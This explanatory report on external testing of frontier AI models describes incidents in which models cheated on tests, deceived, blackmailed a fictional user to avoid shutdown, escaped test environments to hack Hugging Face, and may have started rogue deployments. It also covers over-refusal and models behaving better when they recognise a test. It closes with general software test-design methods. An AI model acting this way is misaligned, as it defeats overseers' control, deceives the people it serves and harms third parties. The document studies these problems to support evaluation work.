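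For the November assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw training data, records of how Anthropic staff used AI, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic declined a small number of requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mainly for data analysis.

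A reviewer with only a report can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but can't easily tell whether the company left out inconvenient evidence or misread its own data. Wider access made a difference in November. thezvi quotes METR as saying that its view of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing for experiments, changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who had stopped after the first batch of documents would have reached a different conclusion. METR concluded that its final view might also be wrong.

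Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Outside readers can therefore learn that important evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but they can't judge how strong it is.

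The redactions matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another analyst might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot check. This applies to the estimate that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, since Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. It also applies to METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was in sight, because the public version also omits the analysis of bottlenecks.

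Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument about competitors is plausible, but a government body or a second evaluator could still examine the full report of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic, without publishing it.

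Tests of released models avoid much of this difficulty, because other people can run the same models. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on its evaluations of public models. Such tests can't replace the missing evidence about Anthropic. thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The main evidence against that view comes from the unreleased models.

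## What outside evaluators of frontier AI models found, and what followed

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly checked claims the company had already made. When outsiders look for defects instead, agreement with the developer matters less than whether they find something it missed and whether anyone then fixes it. Published evaluations usually describe their findings at length but give less detail about what changed afterwards, and very few cover what the developer already knew.

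Published evaluations are also a biased sample. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators, and a finding that led to a quick fix makes a better announcement than a month of tests that found nothing. Suppose outsiders carry out 20 evaluations and 5 find something new. If all 5 are published but only 3 of the other 15 are, readers will see new findings in 5 of 8 reports, or 63%, when the true rate is 25%. The bias can also run the other way, because a developer that controls publication may hold back a finding that embarrasses it.

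### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, mostly with developers' voluntary cooperation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with them.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI fixed both within one business day. AISI, which had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May, submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes and retrained some of its filters. Anthropic wrote that the institutes' findings led it to restructure some of the safeguards on its Claude models instead of only patching individual weaknesses.

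The two vulnerabilities CAISI found clearly add to what the developer's own testing had found. AISI's reports are harder to count as additions, because some may describe weaknesses that OpenAI's own testers had also noticed. The evidence for the repairs comes mainly from the companies that made them. Still, these institutes plausibly find things that developers miss, because the companies gave them versions of models without some of the usual safeguards and they employ specialists in subjects that few AI developers know well. The Frontier Model Forum also considers outside assessment particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data.

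A government institute can also run the same tests on rival companies' models. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance if each model was run 100 times, but almost certainly not if each was run 1,000 times. Mowshowitz adds that every model AISI tested tried to cheat to some degree, and that OpenAI's did so consistently more than Anthropic's. OpenAI already knew its models had this tendency, having disclosed similar behaviour in an internal model, so what AISI added was the comparison with another company's models.

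### Apollo Research's warnings about deception

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, specialises in testing AI models for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model often deceived people when that helped it reach its goal. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in May in the system card for the finished model. It attributed the results largely to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions. Its own staff had also noticed this problem, and Anthropic said it had mostly corrected it before release.

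There is only weak evidence that Apollo, an outside evaluator, stopped a dangerous release. Anthropic had found much of the underlying problem itself, and developers don't normally release early versions. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent or shown Anthropic consequences that its own tests had not, but the public account doesn't show whether it did either. Apollo's tests came early enough that Anthropic could still change the model's training. Repeating them on the finished model would have shown how well the repair worked.

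Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that the models may have become better at recognising tests, so part of the fall may reflect only better behaviour when they thought they were being tested.

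Some findings of this kind may not be defects. In July 2025, AISI criticised scheming tests, including many by outside researchers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options until it happened. People who design such tests reply that the tests show what a model can do under particular circumstances, which is worth knowing. That is reasonable, but a count of such findings doesn't measure how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. A control condition would help show what causes the behaviour. If a model lies in 10% of runs when a lie would save it from shutdown and in 9% when nothing is at stake, the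 threat of shutdown explains very little of the lying.

### Two developers exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Most of the models tested, except o3, were prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Claude models were good at following the right instructions when different people's instructions conflicted, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards.

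OpenAI already knew about at least one of these problems, having withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users too much. OpenAI pointed out that its next model, GPT-5, was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy and resistance to misuse. But it had launched GPT-5 before the companies published their results, and had probably done most of the work on it before the exercise, so the improvement is poor evidence that Anthropic's tests changed anything. Neither company's findings could affect the release of the models tested, because people were already using them.

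The design is still attractive because each company had developed its tests largely on its own models, so exchanging them gave each model tests that its developer hadn't chosen, with little extra work. The exchange also exposed a disagreement about what counts as a defect. Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, which avoided false statements, while OpenAI's answered more and made more mistakes. A lawyer might prefer unnecessary refusals to false answers, while someone brainstorming might prefer the reverse.

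Rivals have a motive to look hard for each other's faults, but each also knows the other will publish next. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. According to Mezha, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August over a possible breach of its terms of use.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a *rogue deployment* inside the company that built them. METR defines this as a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

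METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made those deployments highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months. Each company presumably knew most of the facts about itself, but only METR saw private evidence from all four. The report assesses risk rather than listing defects, so it's hard to say what it changed.

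The project also drew on a more conventional search for defects, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this identified several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's staff had no record of them, the outside testing found defects that the company's own testing had missed.

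METR disclosed several compromises behind the May report. Any participant could have withdrawn without METR revealing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The four companies could redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with these companies affected such decisions, so the published findings probably somewhat favour the companies.

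METR stood by the report's conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI did something close to what METR had warned about. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model.

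According to Mowshowitz, the break-in was reported to the authorities before either company understood what was happening. It was therefore an *escaped defect*, a defect found after the stage at which it should have been caught.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

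The investigators had a lot to cover in the time available. Their scope was 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research, which also published the report. Charnock and colleagues write that the team couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also raises more general objections. A model may do serious harm while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on the controls around the model, which outsiders can't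 test if they receive only the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Apollo is clearly right about timing in the case of the unreleased model, since an evaluation that starts in September can't prevent a break-in in July. But tests of finished models could have provided a warning. Mowshowitz reports that AISI also found high rates of attempted cheating in the older models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, most often by attacking a system other than the target. Hugging Face was attacked in roughly this way. When a finished model shows such a tendency, its developer has a reason to strengthen the controls around the next one.

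OpenAI had already taken an internal model offline for months because the model kept trying to get out of its test environments. The company therefore knew about the tendency, but not about the flaw in its containment. An embedded evaluator might have missed the flaw too, since the agents used a previously unknown software vulnerability. Someone checking how closely OpenAI monitored its agents would have had a better chance of finding a problem, because the attack went on for days.

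Apollo's argument therefore supports examining a company's controls more strongly than it counts against testing finished models. Apollo also had an interest in the matter, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

There are options between these two kinds of testing. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals, such as when a model exceeds the previous best during training, when a company connects it to new tools, or when research elsewhere makes new abilities possible. This would catch some problems earlier without placing evaluators inside the company, but it would still reveal little about the company's controls.

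### When the outside test environment fails

Outside evaluators can introduce defects. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems from test environments run by a third party. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an evaluation with the firm Irregular. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

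SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario, then fixed it. The two developers are competitors with separate staff and models, but they bought tests from the same supplier and so were exposed to the same mistake. This is the problem of shared tools from the earlier probability models. Here the developer was in effect checking the outside tester, and Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records.

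### The case for working inside

Charnock and colleagues give several reasons for embedding evaluators in a company. Evaluators can use sensitive systems under the company's own physical security, and can examine monitoring and permissions that exist only inside the company. When they find something odd, they can ask the people who built the system. They may find weaknesses before an incident, and if one happens, they already know the company's systems. Regulators in other industries do something similar when they inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site.

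Direct evidence from AI companies is still limited. METR's three weeks at Anthropic produced new findings. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood reported in October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot, and OpenAI says it has repaired them, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders had hardly examined such systems before, and the first people to search usually find the easiest problems, so later visits with the same methods will probably find less.

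Developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, but Apollo Research also argues that understanding how scheming emerges probably takes different skills from building models. An outside organisation, it adds, can spread the cost of those skills over several developers. That works only if many developers admit evaluators, since one company wouldn't provide enough work.

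However, access does not guarantee useful results, an objection summarized in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Suppose a company lets an evaluator read 10,000 records of agents at work and the evaluator finds nothing wrong. This is decent evidence if the evaluator drew the records at random from the full set, but it may be nearly worthless if the company picked them. Even a random sample of 10,000 has about a 14% chance of missing a problem that occurs in 1 record in 5,000.

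Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to make the results more useful by having evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. In Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, one claim is that models have not attempted to subvert the company's control during internal use. Evaluators know what evidence to look for when they test a claim like this, and it can turn out to be false. As with the robustness testing described earlier, the disadvantage is that nobody looks where the developer has made no claim. METR's pilot assignment is more open. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run.

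### The evaluators' conditions and the companies' terms

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of the letter's five conditions is that companies should protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The table compares the other four with the first arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources are Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

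| Condition | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic's first embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | Accenture, which Anthropic pays and which already runs a joint business group with it |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four, each with its own subject | One so far, with talks about pilots with nonprofits |
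| Publication, with redactions only for interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Standards for reporting not yet settled |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | For Apollo, agreed claims, models and periods, and employees approved in advance. No assessor can read internal Slack messages | Access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic |

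OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the November terms fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

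The restriction on conversations probably does more than the other restrictions to keep evaluators from finding problems the developer missed. Employees chosen by the company are likely to describe problems it already knows about. An evaluator looking for unknown defects would learn more from an engineer who has noticed something odd and whose managers haven't listened.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep some true and important information out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has declined and how this limits the report's conclusions.

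The four organisations also do different kinds of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which comes close to checking what the developer's suite misses. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check.

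### Confidentiality and money

Companies have real reasons to limit access. They worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, CNA reports. An evaluator who works at OpenAI this year and at Anthropic next year will remember things from both, even without meaning to pass anything on. Charnock and colleagues recognise this risk. They also note that an evaluator might uncover misconduct with legal consequences, a risk companies may be less keen to mention. They suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and having them wait before they work for a competitor. Few people can do this work, however, and waiting periods would reduce the number of companies each one could visit.

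Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a private test, it may train its next model on them, even accidentally, and the test loses much of its value. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore treat confidentiality as something both sides need in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

Payment is the more obvious conflict of interest. Accenture has business with Anthropic that it could lose, and the Evaluator Forum's letter opposes such arrangements. Accenture may still do careful work, as accounting firms often do for paying clients. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are not yet settled. But even an evaluator that takes no money depends on being invited back, as METR's decisions about its May report illustrate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship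 as lopsided because evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked several evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Evaluators who expect AI to be dangerous may be quicker to see danger in an ambiguous result. That bias would push towards more alarming findings, while the need for access pushes towards milder ones, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Publishing enough evidence for others to judge the findings would help with both.

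### What developers and outsiders report on

The cases so far are individual stories, and most are about catastrophic risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined more ordinary harms on a larger scale. It covered 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scored these on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It also included interviews with developers.

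Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could authoritatively report where their data came from, what training cost or how they treated moderators. According to the interviews, developers gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them.

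The difference in rigour is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for each subject by name, so the papers sampled on bias were chosen because they were about bias. A developer's release report has to cover everything from programming ability to price, so it will devote less space to any one subject. Reuel and colleagues also generally required third-party papers to have passed peer review, which removed weaker work only from the third-party sample. The study measured what developers reported, so a company that tested thoroughly for bias and published nothing would look the same as one that never tested.

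The study's evidence for a division of labour between developers and outside evaluators is more convincing than its evidence for a difference in quality, because the former doesn't depend on how the sample was chosen. Outside testing cannot reveal what a company paid its moderators, for example. The study excluded evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo, which mostly concern other subjects such as biosecurity, so its results may not apply to them.

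### How often companies respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined what happened after outsiders reported a problem. It identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk.

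A specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, counted as a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This standard is demanding, and companies may have done more than they published. For example, Anthropic's correction of the early version of Claude Opus 4 could fail to meet the standard, because Anthropic had noticed the underlying problem itself and had no particular reason to credit Apollo.

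The study is therefore a better measure of public accountability than of safety. Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems. If they had quietly repaired half of the 154, the share with no action would be 43%. The 86% also doesn't show how many findings were new to the companies. A company might say nothing about a finding because it already knew of the problem and had started work on it, or because it thought the outsiders were wrong.

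Selection also affects this response rate. The sample includes only published findings, so it excludes problems that an evaluator reported privately and a company then fixed without either mentioning it. Counting these cases would probably raise the rate. However, companies have good reason to publicise their fixes, and public claims that a fix worked aren't always true. The researchers couldn't know what companies did in private, which is part of their complaint.

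Some of the people who measured the problem have also recommended a remedy. Stephen Casper, who worked on the Belfer study, and Anka Reuel co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which proposes that developers publish a plan for acting on evaluators' recommendations and report on their progress. A researcher's expectations could influence judgements such as whether a response is "proportionate", though this doesn't make their counts wrong.

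Governments did little more than companies did in response. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one of these involved binding action. The researchers contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where established oversight bodies have formal ways to get access, require fixes and check that they work. An AI evaluator who reports a weakness usually has to wait for the developer to announce a fix, and may then need the developer's permission to test it.

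## Designing tests that complement the developer's suite

Independent testers can often choose what to test, though they can rarely make a developer fix what they find. The probability models imply that independent testing adds most when it catches the kinds of defect that the developer's suite tends to miss. Testers can therefore work out what the developer has tested, choose tests for the defects it probably missed, and then estimate how many remain undiscovered.

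### Mapping the developer's tests

A *coverage matrix* is a table that matches requirements with the tests that check them. At Scania, Bisht and colleagues had to do the matching by hand, because each level of testing used its own formats for requirements and tests. Slightly simplified, their procedure has four steps:

1. List the functions that each component offers, such as detecting a vehicle ahead, and the electronic signals that each function uses.
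2. Match every test to the requirement it checks, and every requirement to the functions it involves.
3. Record the equivalence class from which each test takes its inputs.
4. Compare all the tests that use the same function, and mark the repeats and gaps.

The signals connect tests that seem unrelated. If the camera reports the vehicle ahead on a certain signal, and a test of the complete truck monitors that signal, the test uses the camera's function even if it never mentions the camera.

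The table shows an invented matrix for emergency braking, with an outsider's first plan beside the developer's tests.

| Requirement | Input class | Developer's test | Outsider's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for an obstacle | Stopped truck ahead | D1, simulated radar | T1, simulated radar | Repeat |
| Brake for an obstacle | Slower car ahead | D2, simulated radar | T2, complete truck | Repeat in new surroundings |
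| Brake for an obstacle | Pedestrian ahead | None | None | Gap |
| Don't brake for objects beside the road | Parked car in a narrow street | D3, complete truck | None | Tested once |
| Warn the driver if the radar fails | Snow on the radar | None, because the simulator can't produce it | T3, complete truck | Gap that the outsider closes |

The outsider should probably keep T2, because a real radar may behave differently from a simulated one. T1 adds little in its current form. Bisht and colleagues suggest giving redundant tests different inputs, so T1 could close the gap in the third row by using a pedestrian instead of a stopped truck. They also recommend recording why a requirement couldn't be checked, since a later team with real hardware may be able to check it.

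Mapping can also expose errors in the documents. Besides the gaps at Scania, the researchers found six mismatches between requirements and tests. Two came from an outdated requirements document, two from incompletely described requirements, one from a test that matched no requirement, and one from a requirement that named the wrong signal. A tester who relied on that last requirement could have watched the wrong signal and passed a faulty function.

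The main drawback is the labour involved. The researchers warn that keeping a matrix up to date for a whole vehicle can become impractical. They mapped parts of only three of the truck's 24 control units, choosing the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. This is also a sensible way for an outside tester to limit the work.

A matrix built from the developer's requirements has no row for a requirement the developer forgot. An independent tester can add some rows from other sources, such as customer complaints or accidents involving similar products. Otherwise the matrix may look complete even though both the developer and the tester have overlooked the same danger.

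### Dropping acceptance tests that have already run

Mussa (2015), in *Model Based Test Generation and Optimization*, developed a way to identify acceptance tests that repeat integration tests. The method describes each test as a set of events, such as sending or receiving a message, together with the order in which they must happen. If an integration test contains all the events of an acceptance test in the same order, the company can drop the acceptance test. In symbols, with E for a test's events and R for their order, the condition is

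E(acceptance) ⊆ E(integration) and R(acceptance) ⊆ R(integration)

The integration test may also contain other events, such as messages between components, whereas an acceptance test checks only the inputs and outputs of the system as a whole.

Some integration tests don't qualify for this comparison. Engineers usually add components one at a time, so an early test may need a *stub*, test code that stands in for a missing component. Suppose engineers test the braking computer before the radar is ready. A stub sends the message that an obstacle is 40 metres away, and the computer applies the brakes. The test shows that the computer responds correctly to that message, but not that the real radar will send it in time, or in metres rather than feet. If the company then dropped the matching acceptance test, it might deliver the truck to a customer without ever testing the real radar and computer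 together.

Stubs aren't always labelled, because the program that runs the test may itself stand in for the missing component. Mussa's method detects this by comparing each test with those from later rounds of integration. If the test program sends the radar's message in an early test but the real radar sends it in a later one, the early test used a stand-in and doesn't qualify. Tests from the last round always qualify, because the system is complete by then.

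Mussa tried the method on a small library system with four components and seven acceptance tests. Integration tests had already covered all seven, so the method removed the whole acceptance suite. When he added the components in a different order, two tests, for reserving and returning items, ran with a stand-in for the component that represents library members. The method excluded both, but later tests with the real component replaced them, so all seven acceptance tests were again unnecessary.

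This result shows that the method works, but not how much it would save a company. Mussa attributes the complete overlap to both sets of tests covering the same services, which he says is unusual, and he had not tried the method on an industrial system. Mussa and Khendek also note at the end of their slides, *Acceptance Test Optimization* (2014), that the gain still needs evaluation.

A customer who drops a test because the developer already ran it is trusting the developer's record of the result. That is reasonable if the customer wants to spend the time looking for new defects, but not if the customer wants to know whether the record is accurate.

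### Choosing tests for the likely misses

A matrix shows which requirements have tests, but not how well those tests detect faults. *Mutation analysis* measures this. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a faulty version called a *mutant*, and then runs the suite. If every test still passes, the suite would probably miss a real fault of the same kind.

Suppose the truck should brake when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, and the tool changes "less than 1.5" to "1.5 or less". If the developer tests only 1 second and 2 seconds, both versions give the same results and the mutant survives. Only a test at exactly 1.5 seconds would give different results, so the independent tester knows to add one. If many such mutants survive, the developer has probably neglected boundary values elsewhere too, and the tester can concentrate on them.

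The best evidence for the method comes from Google, which shows surviving mutants to its programmers as they work. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that these programmers wrote more and better tests, and that the mutants were *coupled* with real faults, meaning that tests which detect the mutants would also detect the faults. This is evidence that developers can improve their own suites. An outsider with the same list of mutants should benefit too, but the study did not test that.

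The computing time depends on the number of mutants. A program of 100,000 lines with ten mutants per line would have a million mutants, and if the relevant tests take a minute for each, the analysis needs nearly two years of computer time. Google's system generates only one mutant per line, which would reduce this to about 69 days, and a company can divide that among many computers. People also have to examine the mutants that the tests don't catch, because some changes don't affect what the program does and no test can catch them.

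Mutation analysis also requires the source code and the developer's tests, which many developers won't give to outside testers. Because it works by changing existing code, it can't represent code that the developer forgot to write.

An *operational profile* describes how often users do each thing, and testers can choose inputs in the same proportions. If trucks spend 70% of their time on motorways, 25% in towns and 5% in depots, then 70% of the test inputs would represent motorway driving, 25% towns and 5% depots. This complements a developer's suite that has a few tests for each requirement, regardless of how often users depend on that requirement.

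Sampling this way focuses testing on the defects that users are most likely to meet. It puts less effort into faults like the rarest ones in the IBM systems, which raise a tester's defect count but hardly affect users. The US military's operational tests apply a similar idea, though they also use different testers and surroundings.

The main drawback of sampling tests from an operational profile is the number required. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 sampled tests have a 63% chance of revealing the failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a way to determine the right result for each. Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for rare disasters. If one use in a million could kill someone, the tester should create those conditions deliberately.

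Outsiders can also derive tests from a source the developer didn't use. If the developer worked from the specification, the outsider might interview truck drivers, read accident reports or calculate the correct stopping distance from physics. This is the most promising of the three methods when the specification may be wrong. The earlier experiments with perspective-based reading, the badge reader and tests written by language models support it, though none is conclusive.

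The new source takes time to learn and produces false alarms. When a driver's account contradicts the specification, the driver may be wrong. Someone with authority over the requirements has to settle each disagreement, so an outsider planning this kind of testing should arrange access to that person in advance.

### Estimating how many defects remain

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of a later catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population. The same method, *capture–recapture*, works for defects. If two efforts find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, then

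estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This calculation, which gave 120 defects in the earlier example of a suite and an independent team, assumes that the two parties' misses are unrelated. The program with 1,000 defects, half of them easy for the developer to find and half hard, shows what happens when the misses are related. In the table, the developer and the outsider each find 600 defects.

| Outsider | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered | Actually undiscovered |
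|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile as the developer | 450 | 750 | 800 | 50 | 250 |
| Misses unrelated to the developer's | 360 | 840 | 1,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Reversed profile | 270 | 930 | 1,333 | 403 | 70 |

The estimate of remaining defects is lowest for the pair that leaves the most. A manager who knew only the estimates would think the similar testers had nearly finished and the reversed pair had left hundreds of defects, but the similar pair had left more than three times as many as the reversed pair.

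Dividing the defects into classes can correct this. When both parties have the same profile, each finds 450 of the easy defects, 405 of them in common, and 150 of the hard ones, 45 of them in common. The formula then gives 450 × 450 ÷ 405 = 500 easy defects and 150 × 150 ÷ 45 = 500 hard ones, both correct. It also works for the reversed profile. Real defects aren't labeled easy or hard, but separating them by type, such as timing errors and wrong calculations, may remove part of the bias.

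Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. In the earlier example, if the suite and the team had shared 17 defects instead of 20, the estimate would have risen to 141, and if they had shared 23, it would have fallen to 104. Both parties also have to test the same unrepaired version, so if the developer has already made repairs, the outsider needs an unrepaired copy as well. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same defect.

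The *Good–Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good later published, uses the defects that testers have seen only once. If testers have made n sightings of defects in total, and f₁ defects appear among them exactly once, then

chance that the next sighting is a new defect ≈ f₁ ÷ n

In the earlier model of the Hotmail evaluations, nine identical teams made about 398 reports of 310 different problems, and 232 of those problems appeared in only one report. The estimated share of a tenth team's problems that would be new is 232 ÷ 398, or 58%. This is close to the 55% that the model implies (24 of 44 problems).

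A manager can use this estimate to judge whether more testing of the same kind is worth paying for. It doesn't give the number of remaining defects or predict what a different method would find. It also requires varied tests. If a developer runs one fixed suite a hundred times, every run may find the same defects. Then f₁ is zero, and the estimate wrongly implies that nothing is left to find.

### Applying the methods to AI models

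An AI model has no complete list of requirements, so the rows of a coverage matrix have to come from another source, such as the ways the model could lead to harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year of testing, recommends identifying these specifically and designing tests for each. The institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much the model could help an attacker in another. Each area therefore needs its own row.

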